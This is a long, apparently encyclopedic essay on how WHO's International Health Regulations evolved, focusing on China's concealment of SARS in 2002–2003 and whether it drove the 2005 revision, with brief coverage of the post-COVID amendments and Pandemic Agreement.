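# Outbreak concealment, blame and the rewriting of international health notification rules

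## How states are bound to warn each other of outbreaks

A government that finds a dangerous infectious disease on its territory has a legal duty to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, which alerts other states. In 2003 China hid the extent of SARS, a new and dangerous pneumonia, and two years later the world's governments adopted stricter reporting rules. After COVID-19 governments blamed one another, but they still amended those rules in 2024 and adopted a pandemic treaty in 2025. This order of events doesn't settle whether quarrels over fault prevent better rules or help produce them when a government hides a danger and others suffer for it. New rules followed both quarrels, but they might have come sooner, or been stronger, without the quarrels. Governments now face the same question over accidents with artificial intelligence.

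### WHO and its two ways of making law

The *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946) assigns the agency's work to three organs. The World Health Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, meets yearly to decide policy, approve the budget and adopt rules. The Executive Board, made up of 34 people designated by member states that the Assembly elects, prepares the Assembly's agenda and carries out its decisions. The Secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a Director-General whom the Assembly appoints on the Board's nomination. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but their budget and powers come from member governments, including any silent government they press for information.

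The Assembly can make binding law by treaty or by regulation, and much of what happened after COVID-19 turns on the difference.

The Assembly can adopt a treaty on any matter in WHO's field by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty binds a state only after that state accepts it through its own constitutional procedure, usually called ratification. Members promise to consider acceptance within eighteen months and to give reasons if they have not accepted by then, though they are free never to accept it.

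Regulations reverse the default, so a state that does nothing is bound. After due notice, they come into force for every member except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline. The Assembly may adopt regulations on only five subjects. The relevant one here is quarantine and other procedures against the international spread of disease; the others are technical, such as the naming of diseases and the labelling of medicines. A simple majority seems to be enough, since the Constitution does not list regulations among the questions that need two-thirds.

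The International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on reporting and responding to the international spread of disease, came about in this second way. Kamin-Friedman, Davidovitch and colleagues (2025), in *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*, count 196 states bound by them: the 194 members of WHO, plus Liechtenstein and the Holy See, which joined by choice. The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 is a treaty, and as of November 2026 it binds no state. According to the Pan American Health Organization's release *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*, it will open for signature only after the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Governments have not finished the annex and now aim to bring it to the Assembly in May 2027, according to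 WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

States sometimes opt out of regulations. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the IHR while Canada accepted them, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement.

The easier route covers fewer subjects, at least on paper. Fidler (1996), in *Globalization, international law, and emerging infectious diseases*, doubted that the Assembly could use regulations to make members strengthen their health services, because the Constitution mentions only requirements and procedures against the spread of disease. This was a serious doubt, because a duty to notify is of little use if a country lacks the laboratories to identify its outbreaks. The Assembly nevertheless used the 2005 revision to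 oblige states to build up their capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks. Hardiman (2012), in *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, ranks this among the most substantial duties the revision introduced.

Neither route includes a way to make a state comply. The closest thing to a sanction in WHO's Constitution is the Assembly's power to suspend a member's voting rights and services if it does not pay its dues "or in other exceptional circumstances". The Constitution does not specifically link that power to a failure to report an outbreak.

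### From the sanitary conferences to IHR 1969

Until the mid-nineteenth century, each state set its own quarantine rules. In 1851 the first International Sanitary Conference met in Paris to discuss common measures against cholera, plague and yellow fever. Kirchhelle and Podolsky (2022), in *An Awkward Fit*, count fourteen such conferences, and the earliest convention they list dates from 1892, forty-one years after the Paris meeting. The empires and nation states involved wanted to stop diseases spreading, mostly from Asia, to Europe and North America, and they worried about the effect of epidemics on trade. They left reporting and quarantine to national authorities. In 1907 they founded a permanent office in Paris to collect and share news of outbreaks.

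In 2000, Cash and Narasimhan wrote in *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* that poorer countries had already failed to report some outbreaks under these early treaties because they feared how other states would respond.

That fear is central to what *Emerging Trends in International Law Concerning Global Infectious Disease Control* (Fidler, 2003) calls the "classical regime". A state with an outbreak of a listed disease had to tell the others, and they had to keep any restrictions on trade and travel within what science and public health could justify. The two duties can be read as a bargain in which the reporting government discloses information that may harm it greatly, and its neighbours promise in return not to overreact. If they overreact anyway, the next government with an outbreak has less reason to report it.

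WHO inherited this arrangement. In 1951 the Assembly adopted the International Sanitary Regulations, which covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. Governments had 24 hours to notify WHO of an outbreak of cholera, plague or yellow fever. In 1969 the International Health Regulations replaced these rules (IHR 1969, to distinguish them from the 2005 version). The Assembly adopted them during the Hong Kong influenza pandemic, but it did not put influenza on the list or give WHO significant new powers. After smallpox was eradicated, amendments in 1981 reduced the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever.

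### Why IHR 1969 failed

WHO conceded in a 1975 publication, which Fidler cited in 1996, that the rules had not worked satisfactorily during serious outbreaks.

AIDS, one of the largest epidemics of the century, showed how bad the gap in coverage was. The Assembly never put the disease on the list, so no government had a duty to notify WHO of cases, however many it found. Ebola and every other new infection fell outside the list too. Many states also adopted policies to keep out people with HIV, and experts judged that some of these policies violated the regulations' duty of restraint.

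Even for the three listed diseases, IHR 1969 authorized WHO to use only information that member states provided, as Fidler pointed out in 2003. A newspaper report of cholera or a doctor's e-mail had no standing under the rules, so a government could keep WHO officially uninformed by saying nothing. In practice, WHO was also collecting reports from unofficial sources in the last few years before SARS, through a network that verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries between July 1998 and August 2001. Fidler objected that the regulations gave this work no legal basis, both because the sources were unofficial and because most of the diseases were not on the list.

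Then there was the money. Cash and Narasimhan worked through two outbreaks in which a government reported and paid for it.

Cholera broke out in Peru in January 1991. By 9 February, health authorities had reported 66 deaths, and 1,859 people had gone into hospital with clinically diagnosed cholera. Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador banned perishable food from Peru. Argentina banned its fish and suspended an international football match. The European Community boycotted Peruvian fish within two weeks of the outbreak's start and later banned all imports from Peru. Cash and Narasimhan put Peru's 1991 losses at more than $770 million in trade and $150 million in tourism. Peru sought compensation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world's trade treaty at the time. Some alarm abroad was reasonable, since the epidemic spread through the region and had caused more than a million cases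 and 9,642 deaths by September 1994. The food bans were much harder to defend, because nobody had ever documented a cholera outbreak caused by food imported across a border, as WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pointed out in April 1991.

On 20 September 1994 a hospital in Surat, in western India, admitted seven patients with what looked like pneumonia, and two died within a day. The bacteria in the patients' sputum resembled those that cause plague, and officials declared an outbreak at once rather than wait a week for laboratory confirmation. As many as 500,000 people fled Surat and the area around it. India notified WHO as the regulations required, examined departing travellers for symptoms and fumigated cargo. Although WHO had asked for no restrictions on trade or travel, countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean stopped flights, Bangladesh and three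 Gulf states stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods. Most estimates of India's losses exceed $2 billion.

Officials reported 876 cases of plague and 52 deaths. An Indian public health institute later concluded that none of the cases met WHO's bacteriological standard for plague, though a WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat. Peru and Vietnam each reported more confirmed plague cases than India in 1993 and 1994, but nobody restricted trade or travel with either country because of it.

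Both governments reported their outbreaks, so these cases are evidence of what reporting could cost, but not that anyone hid an outbreak. Cash and Narasimhan predicted that other governments, having watched India, would probably be more reluctant to report, which seems plausible. The notification did not cause all of India's losses. Television was showing people in masks fleeing Surat, and importers stopped taking Indian goods before governments announced any policy. With half a million people on the move, India could hardly have kept the outbreak quiet, and it would have lost some of the $2 billion whatever officials told WHO. The temptation to conceal should be greatest when an outbreak is still small and unnoticed, because silence might then prevent the entire loss. That is also when a warning is most useful to other countries.

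Officials in Surat acted quickly and used a case definition broad enough to catch every possible case, which together produced an alarming count that the laboratory evidence did not support. A government that waits a week for a test result to avoid this kind of error can fairly call the delay scientific caution, but a government that wants to hide an outbreak can give the same explanation.

A longer list of diseases would not have been enough to repair IHR 1969. Cash and Narasimhan warned that making more diseases reportable would give other states more occasions to put up barriers, and so give affected states more reasons to keep quiet. A revision had to address the losses that states suffered for reporting as well as their duty to report. In March 2003, as the world was learning of SARS, Fidler doubted that the revision then under way would do either, and thought it might be the end of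 the classical regime.

### The main steps, 1995 to November 2026

Hardiman gives the dates down to 2009, and Kamin-Friedman and colleagues most of those from 2020 to 2024.

- **May 1995:** The World Health Assembly asks WHO's staff to revise IHR 1969.
- **28 May 2003:** With SARS not yet over, the Assembly passes a further resolution on the revision.
- **23 May 2005:** The Assembly adopts the revised regulations, IHR 2005.
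- **June 2007:** IHR 2005 enters into force.
- **25 April 2009:** WHO convenes the first emergency committee under IHR 2005, over a new influenza.
- **2020:** The Assembly calls for an independent review of the response to COVID-19.
- **May 2021:** The review panel recommends that governments consider a pandemic treaty.
- **By December 2021:** Member states have set up a body to negotiate one.
- **1 June 2024:** The Assembly adopts amendments to IHR 2005 by consensus.
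- **20 May 2025:** The Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement and leaves the annex on pathogens for later.
- **September 2025:** The 2024 amendments enter into force for most states.
- **22 January 2026:** The United States leaves WHO, by its own account, as Rebel News reports.
- **May 2026:** The annex misses its deadline, and member states extend the talks.
- **13 November 2026:** Another round ends with the annex unfinished, and WHO gives May 2027 as the new target.

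## What concealment is, and what China concealed about SARS

Concealing an outbreak means knowing about it and withholding or falsifying information that others need. A government may also report an outbreak late because it has not noticed it (ignorance), because it has noticed something odd but lacks the laboratories or staff to investigate (incapacity), or because officials take too long to pass a report along (slow procedure). Officials may also say something false that they believe, which is an honest error. A hospital abroad may go without a warning in any of these cases, so the lack of a warning does not show that anyone hid the outbreak.

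People can know about an outbreak before they know its cause. No laboratory confirmed the SARS virus until March 2003, but doctors could know much earlier that an unexplained pneumonia was spreading to hospital staff, which was reason enough to warn hospitals elsewhere. Concealment does not depend on motive, so an official who keeps quiet about an outbreak is concealing it whether the aim is to prevent panic or to win a promotion.

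### November and December 2002: a disease nobody had noticed

The earliest known patient, a 45-year-old village leader in Foshan, a city in southern China's Guangdong Province, fell ill on 16 November 2002. *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004) explains that investigators found his case only in a retrospective search. It counts three people who fell ill in November, 19 in December and 173 in January. Three cases of pneumonia among Guangdong's 85 million people would have been hard to notice.

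WHO was nevertheless asking questions within weeks. In late November the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian system that scans news media for signs of disease, picked up reports of an influenza outbreak in mainland China. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 5 and 11 December, and on 12 December it received a detailed reply. The reply stated that Chinese investigators had examined 23 influenza viruses and confirmed type B in all but one, and that the number of cases was normal for the season. *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* (2004), by Heymann and Rodier, who both worked at WHO, describes the reply and calls the information reassuring.

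Ge (2025), in *Empowered by Information*, says instead that China dismissed WHO's request. Heymann and Rodier's account is more reliable, because Heymann ran WHO's work on communicable diseases and they describe the contents of the reply. They also explain how an accurate reply could miss SARS. Later investigation suggests that influenza and SARS were both circulating in Guangdong in late November, so a laboratory looking for influenza would have found influenza.

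According to slides that Heymann presented for WHO (2003), the unofficial report of 27 November also mentioned a government recommendation to isolate anyone with symptoms. If the slides are right, someone in Guangdong was worried, which does not fit the reading above well. But with so few SARS cases in the province, the worry was more likely about influenza. Nothing in the December exchange shows that China knew of a new disease and hid it.

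Foreign observers also had limited capacity. The Canadian network collected articles in Chinese, but its analysts translated only the titles of some of them, according to a chronology in *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (Peterson, 2008) based on work by US government auditors. The network issued its first English report on the outbreak on 21 January.

### January 2003: the "top secret" report

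By January health officials knew they were dealing with something new. A restaurant chef who had returned ill to Heyuan in December had infected six health workers there and the doctor who rode with him in the ambulance to Guangzhou, the provincial capital. A team of experts went to Heyuan on 2 January, and the province's disease control centre later found clusters in six other cities. Experts from the Ministry of Health in Beijing arrived in Guangzhou on 20 January.

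Yanzhong Huang of Seton Hall University describes in the Institute of Medicine's *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004) how a joint team from the ministry and the province investigated cases in the city of Zhongshan. The team sent a report to the provincial health bureau on 27 January (Peterson gives 23 January). The report was marked "top secret", so only the province's top health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but few people noticed it because most staff were away for the Chinese New Year.

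Slow procedure caused the three-day delay, which probably mattered less than the secrecy marking. The marking prevented Guangdong's health authorities from discussing the disease with other provinces or with Hong Kong. Under the rules implementing China's State Secrets Law, every outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret until the Ministry of Health, or a body it had authorized, announced it. A doctor or journalist who disclosed an outbreak before then risked punishment for leaking.

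A rule like this makes it hard to distinguish concealment from procedure. Nobody in Guangdong had to decide to hide the outbreak, because it stayed secret until someone with authority disclosed it. It would be unfair to accuse a doctor of concealment for keeping quiet under threat of punishment. The ministry had less excuse, since it could end the secrecy with an announcement and had sent its own experts to investigate.

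How long the ministry knowingly stayed silent depends on when it learned of the disease. Huang believes it knew in January. Chan, Chen and Xu (2010), in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*, say the province notified the central government on 8 February. The ministry's own team was in Guangzhou on 20 January, which favours Huang's date.

The secret report was less alarming than its marking suggests. It neither mentioned signs that the disease was considerably contagious nor called for rigorous precautions. Huang attributes this to poor knowledge of the disease, but the omission is still odd given how many health workers one patient had infected in Heyuan a month earlier.

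In early February the province began to act as if it understood the danger. On 3 February it ordered hospitals to report every case using a standard form and case definition, and on 9 February it issued guidelines on infection control. New cases were then peaking at about 55 a day, and the public had still heard nothing official.

### February and March: partial disclosure, then a blackout

The public first heard about the outbreak through rumour. On 8 February people in Guangzhou began texting one another about a deadly flu. According to the SARS Expert Committee's *SARS in Hong Kong*, Hong Kong's health department tried to contact the authorities in Guangzhou and Guangdong on 10 February, after local media reported the outbreak. It received no response and turned to the ministry in Beijing the same day. WHO's Beijing office also received an e-mail that day about a disease in Guangdong that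 had supposedly killed more than 100 people.

On 11 February provincial health officials announced 305 cases at press conferences. WHO's *Revision of the International Health Regulations* (2003) records that the ministry gave WHO the same total, with five deaths. By 14 February the ministry had added that the cases went back to 16 November and that the outbreak was coming under control.

Much of this was true. The count was probably low, since Xu and colleagues date 195 cases to before the end of January and put the peak a week later. But *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* puts the early lag between detecting a case and reporting it at eight to nine days, which could explain much of the shortfall. New cases in Guangdong did fall sharply in the first half of February. Officials still offered more reassurance than their knowledge supported. Guangzhou's city government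 announced on 11 February that the illness was "comprehensively" under effective control, while provincial officials were admitting that they had no effective drugs and had contained the outbreak only tentatively.

A week later, on 18 February, the chief virologist of China's disease control centre announced that the cause was chlamydia, a type of bacterium, after examining just two samples. He was wrong, but it seems to have been an honest error, and he was still defending the idea at the end of March.

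The ministry's handling of the evidence against him is harder to excuse. In Peterson's chronology, military researchers confirmed on 21 March that a coronavirus caused SARS, and the army passed their results to the ministry, which did not announce them. Three laboratories in WHO's network isolated the virus independently within days, so this silence probably did other countries little harm. But on 11 April, two researchers at Beijing's Institute of Virology mentioned the coronavirus theory in an interview, and the ministry reprimanded them and banned further circulation of their comments. The honest error had become concealment, because the ministry now had better evidence and was keeping it from the public.

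The press blackout is a clearer case of concealment, because ignorance and bureaucratic delay cannot explain an order to stop reporting. On 23 February, after some journalists had questioned officials' handling of SARS, Guangdong's propaganda bureau made the media stop covering the disease. The halt lasted through the run-up to the March session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, which was to mark the start of a new government. Officials had known about the disease for weeks, and hospitals elsewhere in the country needed to know about it.

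WHO learned little more than the Chinese public did. The ministry invited WHO experts to China, but they could not enter Guangdong until 2 April, eight days after they arrived (Chan and colleagues give 3 April). For six weeks WHO had only the figure of 305 cases, although hospitals in Guangdong had been under orders since early February to report each case immediately by telephone. On 26 March the ministry raised its figures to 792 cases, with 31 deaths in Guangdong. US government auditors concluded in GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004) that an initial lack of cooperation from Chinese officials had delayed WHO's response.

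### Beijing, and who "China" was

Officials in the capital also hid the epidemic from one another. In early March, military hospitals briefed their medical staff on the dangers of SARS and told them not to publicize it, in case the news disturbed the Congress. The army, which ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, had admitted many SARS patients but withheld its figures from the Ministry of Health until mid-April. The city government refused the ministry's help and hid the scale of the outbreak from the Communist Party's central leadership until April. On 2 April, a cabinet meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao relied on the ministry's briefing and declared SARS "already" under effective control.

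The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, then told a news conference that China was safe. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at one of the military hospitals, e-mailed two television stations and accused Zhang of lying. Neither station pursued the story, but *Time* published it on its website on 9 April. A later *Time* article revealed that patients had been moved from hospital to hospital during WHO's visits, which is falsification rather than just silence.

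On 17 April the party's top leaders warned officials against covering up cases. On 20 April the authorities dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the ministry announced nine times as many confirmed cases as it had the day before.

Huang attributes all this to the way the Chinese state worked. Officials at every level feared that bad news from their own district would keep them from being promoted, so they distorted what they reported to their superiors. He grants that this happens in other countries too, but argues that democracies reduce the problem because citizens' groups can check on officials, which the Chinese public could not do. The ministry had little power to make officials report truthfully, because territorial governments controlled the money and staff of their own health bureaus and the minister had no seat on the Politburo, the party's leadership body. One of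 the ministry's senior officials said it had to negotiate with other ministries and departments before it could do anything.

On this account, saying that "China" concealed SARS is too simple. Premier Wen's mistaken declaration of 2 April seems to reflect ignorance caused by his own subordinates. Even the minister may not have known how many patients the army was treating when he called China safe, so his statement about Beijing may have been partly an honest error. It is also unclear which authorities kept WHO out of Guangdong. Chan and colleagues credit the provincial government with finally letting the experts in, while Peterson blames China as a whole.

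Other governments, though, had to deal with China as one state, and the central authorities cannot blame the provinces for everything. The ministry gave WHO no figures more recent than February's until late March, and it withheld the army's findings on the virus. The secrecy rules let it decide when anyone could speak. The central government also judged local governments partly by economic growth, which gave them a reason to hide anything that might disturb business. Because it rewarded officials for hiding bad news, it has a weaker claim to ignorance than a government with no laboratories would have.

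The dismissals did not solve the problem of concealment. Estimates suggest that nearly 1,000 officials had been disciplined for a slack response by the end of May. Huang warns that the government's new practice of holding local officials personally accountable for SARS cases made deception more likely, because officials who feared for their posts might well lie. He also saw a pattern after 17 April of reported cases falling after senior leaders demanded fewer.

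Huang still partly defends China. He argues that officials anywhere would have struggled to weigh public health against social stability and economic growth, and that in early 2003 they knew little about the cause of the disease or how it spread. Even Canada had difficulty controlling it. In this sense he calls SARS "a natural disaster, not a humanmade one".

Other SARS outbreaks offer some support for this. Margesson and Salaam (2003), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, a report for the US Congress, note that some critics found the information from Toronto incomplete and late. In Taiwan, the president suggested that officials at a Taipei hospital had tried to cover up an outbreak, and the city fined that hospital and four others for delaying reports. These examples show that officials in democracies can also be tempted to conceal outbreaks, but they are much smaller than what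 happened in China, and in Taiwan the authorities exposed the suspected cover-up themselves.

Vietnam's response to SARS makes it hard to attribute China's conduct to its political system alone. Vietnam is also a one-party state, and it was the poorest of the countries that SARS hit, but it reported promptly, asked WHO for help and on 28 April became the first to stop local transmission. Its task was easier, however, because a single traveller had brought the disease in, and he spent less than three days among the public before going into hospital.

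### The gap in the law

China broke no specific duty to notify WHO by staying silent. Margesson and Salaam point out that member states had no obligation to report SARS because it was not on the short list of diseases in IHR 1969. Plague was on the list, but doctors in Guangzhou had ruled it out by 11 February. If they had found it, China would have had to notify WHO, as India did in 1994 over a far smaller outbreak.

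China's domestic law had a similar gap. Atypical pneumonia was not on the national list of diseases under surveillance, so local officials were not legally accountable for reporting it. Provinces had no duty to publicize an epidemic until the ministry authorized them to. The government did not list SARS until April. Hong Kong made it a notifiable disease only slightly earlier, on 27 March, according to the Hong Kong government's *Public Health Control Measures*.

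China's conduct was still concealment, because whether other people need a warning depends on the facts, not on a treaty. But because of the gap in the International Health Regulations (IHR), other governments could call China's silence dangerous but could not name an article that it had violated.

### What the delay cost

WHO received reports of 8,098 probable cases and 774 deaths in all, according to *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*. Mainland China accounted for more than 5,300 of the cases and 349 of the deaths.

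No one can know whether SARS would still have spread across China and to other countries if the government had been forthright about it, although critics quoted by Margesson and Salaam argued that it would not have. About 22 people had already fallen ill by the end of December, before any expert team had gone to investigate, so no announcement could have prevented those cases.

Liu Jianlun, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong, was ill when he stayed at a Hong Kong hotel on 21 February. He infected at least 16 other guests, who spread SARS in Hong Kong and carried it to Singapore, Toronto and Hanoi. Fleck's *How SARS changed the world in less than six months* traces some 4,000 cases and 550 deaths outside mainland China and Taiwan to his stay.

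More openness might not have stopped him. The outbreak had been public for ten days when he travelled, and Hong Kong had set up a system on 14 February to detect severe cases of atypical pneumonia. A university scientist told a Hong Kong Legislative Council inquiry that he had raised his concern about the many infected health workers in Guangdong with Dr Chan, the territory's director of health.

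An earlier warning might have done more for the hospitals that treated Liu and the people he infected. On 15 March WHO issued emergency travel recommendations and a definition of the disease that doctors could check patients against. WHO reports that Vietnam, Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto, which all had cases before that date, had the largest and most severe outbreaks. After that date, every country with imported cases, except for provinces in China, either prevented further transmission or kept the number of additional cases very low. The comparison is imperfect, because the places that Liu's fellow guests reached first may also have received unusually infectious patients. But it is the best evidence that a warning could save lives, and WHO issued this one before anyone had confirmed the cause.

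Guangdong could have supplied something similar in early February. It had a case definition by 3 February and infection-control guidelines by 9 February. If it had sent both to Hong Kong immediately, they would have arrived before Liu did, and hospitals there might have isolated patients sooner and protected their staff. No one knows how many of the 4,000 cases this would have prevented.

The harm is easier to trace in northern China. When a military hospital in Beijing admitted the region's first SARS patient on 2 March, the doctors in charge had little information about the disease. Another early patient, a businesswoman who had fallen ill in Guangdong, infected ten health workers at two Beijing hospitals, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*. Staff had treated her without protective equipment before anyone suspected SARS. Inner Mongolia's first patient sought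 treatment around 20 March and did not get a correct diagnosis until early April. These failures came weeks after Guangdong had written its guidelines. Beijing eventually had 2,521 probable cases and 191 deaths.

Fewer than 3,000 of Beijing's 66,000 health workers were familiar with respiratory diseases. That shortage would have hampered the city's response to SARS even if Guangdong had shared everything it knew.

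## Whether the SARS concealment caused the 2005 revision

Two years after SARS the World Health Assembly adopted stricter reporting rules, and many people credit the epidemic for them. A typical version, in *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*, is that SARS "pushed" governments into action. A stronger version credits China's silence in particular:

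1. By early 2003 the revision of IHR 1969 had stalled.
2. SARS revived it.
3. The new powers in IHR 2005 answer what China did.
4. So China's concealment caused the revision.

The first three claims are each partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. An epidemic that China had reported promptly might also have revived the talks, and WHO might still have wanted the same powers, since it had been asking for most of them for years.

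### The revision before SARS

The Assembly ordered the revision in May 1995, more than seven years before the first known SARS patient fell ill, and no member state objected. According to Davies, Kamradt-Scott and Rushton (2015), in *Disease Diplomacy*, a history of the revision, four Gulf states proposed it, with Saudi Arabia and Canada as co-sponsors. Heymann, whose WHO department ran the work, traced the request to the suspected plague in Surat in 1994 and Ebola in Kikwit, Zaire, in 1995, which "jammed the switchboards" at WHO. Rodier, Greenspan and colleagues (2007), in *Global Public Health Security*, name the same two outbreaks. Neither outbreak suggested that concealment was the main problem. India had reported the plague and suffered for it, while Ebola was not on the list of diseases that governments had to report.

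WHO's staff sent governments a first draft of the revised regulations in January 1998. It would have required them to report worrying clusters of six kinds of illness, including acute respiratory syndrome, before anyone knew the cause. It would also have allowed WHO to receive information from sources other than governments. Under these rules China would probably have had to report the Guangdong pneumonia in January 2003.

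Work on the revision then stalled. WHO tested reporting by syndrome in 22 countries and concluded that it did not suit binding regulations. The draft did not go to the Executive Board in 1999 as planned. Johan Giesecke, who managed the revision in 1999 and 2000, recalled that a tobacco treaty was getting all the resources and that senior staff took little interest. Davies and colleagues describe the late 1990s as a near standstill.

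But work on the revision had resumed well before SARS. In May 2001 the Assembly endorsed WHO's new network for tracking outbreaks and the principle that WHO could act on unofficial reports. Support was general, with the notable exception of China's representative. In 2002 WHO's staff published ten proposals for the new rules. Under these, governments would report any "public health emergency of international concern", roughly an outbreak that threatens other countries, whatever the disease. WHO would use unofficial information, and governments would have to answer its verification requests to confirm or deny reports from other sources. Each country would have a contact point for WHO and enough capacity to detect and analyse outbreaks. Governments could also notify WHO in confidence, which the old rules did not allow.

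The timetable for the revision also predates WHO's recognition of SARS as a new disease. In January 2003, weeks before that recognition, WHO gave the Executive Board a plan to have the revised rules ready for the Assembly of May 2005. WHO repeated the plan in a report dated 24 March, which does not mention SARS. In that report, WHO also called governments' reluctance to report outbreaks "promptly and frankly" a major obstacle, and attributed it to fear of losing trade and tourism. WHO had therefore identified concealment as a general problem without using SARS in China as an example.

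The Assembly adopted the rules in May 2005, when WHO had planned, so SARS did not bring the date forward, but it may well have prevented further delay. Staff had already missed their 1999 target, and the new plan had postponed by a year the May 2004 deadline they set after the 2001 resolution. By March 2003, only six of WHO's more than 190 member governments (Australia, Burkina Faso, China, Latvia, Turkey and the United States) had sent written comments on the proposals, which suggests that most weren't paying much attention.

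### What changed in May 2003

Heymann said later that member states "never engaged in earnest until after the SARS outbreak". His office had spent years trying to get their attention, so he had some interest in telling the story this way. But the Assembly's conduct in May 2003 mostly supports his account.

The Executive Board had recommended the resolution in January. On 16 May WHO published it with changes that Brundtland, the Director-General, proposed because of SARS. The changes appear to include new requests that she take account of unofficial reports, alert other countries to serious threats and send teams to study outbreaks. Each request matches a problem WHO had just had with China, which had given it a single figure for six weeks and kept its experts out of Guangdong.

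On 28 May the Assembly passed the resolution, WHA56.28, after softening two of these requests. Brundtland's version would have had her alert other countries after informing the government concerned. In the version WHO published as adopted, she still had to inform that government rather than ask its permission, but she had to follow criteria and procedures "jointly developed with Member States". The text on field studies changed more. Brundtland had proposed that WHO conduct them after informing the government, but the Assembly asked her to collaborate with national authorities in conducting them, so a government could keep a team out by refusing to collaborate.

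WHO announced the same day, in the news release *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), that the resolution "confirms and underlines" its authority to investigate outbreaks on the spot. The resolution is weaker than that suggests. Even with SARS still spreading, governments would not agree to inspections without the host country's cooperation.

The resolution also set up a working group, open to all member states, to negotiate the final text, and urged every government to name officials whom WHO could reach at any hour. In a separate resolution on SARS, WHA56.29, the Assembly asked WHO to use the lessons of the epidemic in revising the rules. SARS led to these measures, but in WHA56.28 the Assembly fairly described it as having "given concrete expression" to problems that WHO had already identified.

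### What governments disputed in 2004 and 2005

WHO circulated a new draft in January 2004 and held regional consultations that year. Mary Whelan, who chaired the negotiations, remembered an "absolute common sense of purpose". Nobody seriously opposed covering more than three diseases, according to Davies and colleagues, but governments disagreed about almost everything that followed from it.

Some negotiators wanted a longer fixed list of diseases, while others wanted no list. Governments worried about trivial notifications and about the politics of reporting an outbreak when a neighbour had not. They also asked how the rules would fit with existing agreements on chemical and radiological accidents. The negotiators settled on a test for judging unfamiliar events, along with lists of named diseases. A single case of any of four diseases, including SARS, always required notification. The negotiators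 kept chemical and radiological events in the rules because people may show symptoms before anyone knows the cause.

*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (Baker and Fidler, 2006) reports that British researchers had tried a draft of the test on 30 events from a national disease bulletin for 2003. The draft would have made 12 of them reportable, including every event the researchers considered a potential international emergency. This suggests that the test would catch the serious outbreaks but also produce some unnecessary reports.

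During the consultations, governments also added a 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO after assessing an event. Governments had already accepted 24 hours for cholera, plague and yellow fever in 1951, although Davies and colleagues treat the deadline as new. The revision applied it to unknown diseases for the first time. Several governments doubted that poorer countries could meet the deadline, and the negotiators gave states five years to build the necessary capacity, with two possible extensions of two years each. Baker and Fidler call this grace period a necessary compromise. It was also a large concession, since a country without laboratories can miss an outbreak without meaning to hide it.

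The argument about unofficial sources was more directly about concealment. Governments accepted that WHO could use reports from doctors, journalists or anyone else, but insisted that it consult the affected state before making them public. This gave WHO a limited form of information authority, the power to tell other states about an outbreak without the affected state's consent.

Governments were just as concerned about Brundtland's conduct. During SARS she had advised travellers to avoid certain places, at great cost to those places, and lawyers disputed whether she had the authority. The January 2004 draft would have let the Director-General alone decide whether to issue such recommendations, and member states refused. Some argued that this would interfere with their rights under world trade law, which has its own rules on health measures. Others objected that an international organization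 should not judge the measures of a sovereign state. Under the compromise, the Director-General must first consult a committee of experts, and states that go beyond WHO's recommendations must justify their barriers scientifically. Davies and colleagues suggest that the new procedure may have made it harder for a Director-General to announce an outbreak. If so, SARS changed the rules partly by making governments wary of WHO.

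Only two years after China's silence about SARS, governments still did not accept penalties for concealment that might one day apply to themselves. The 1998 draft had proposed an arbitration committee to settle disputes over barriers, with some enforcement through the Assembly. Critics of IHR 2005 complain that it has no mechanism for enforcing its rules or penalizing a state that breaks them.

A few countries qualified their acceptance after the Assembly had adopted the text. The United States entered a reservation that it would apply the rules consistently with its federal system, under which its states hold some of the relevant powers. India reserved the right to treat countries with yellow fever more strictly. Neither reservation challenged WHO's use of unofficial reports, but the American one touched on a weakness that SARS had exposed. In its report to the Assembly in May 2003, WHO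 had noted that some national governments struggled to get information from their own provinces and territories. Wilson, McDougall and Upshur (2005), in *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma*, likewise stress that responding to a pandemic takes cooperation between local, regional and national governments.

### How WHO and other governments treated China

For a few weeks in April 2003, WHO's criticism of China was unusually open. Brundtland said publicly that it would have helped if China had let international experts in sooner. On 2 April she advised people to postpone non-essential travel to Guangdong and Hong Kong. Davies and colleagues attribute this advice to China's failure to contain the disease and its insistence that most of its cases were ordinary atypical pneumonia. On 16 April Henk Bekedam, WHO's representative in Beijing, told reporters that "the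 international community does not trust their figures".

The travel advice was partly a reward for openness and partly a safety measure, so it is hard to read as blame alone. WHO spared Vietnam and Singapore, which had 238 probable cases and 33 deaths, in part because both countries had disclosed their cases fully. But WHO also issued a warning for Toronto, on 23 April, though Canada had not hidden an epidemic as China had.

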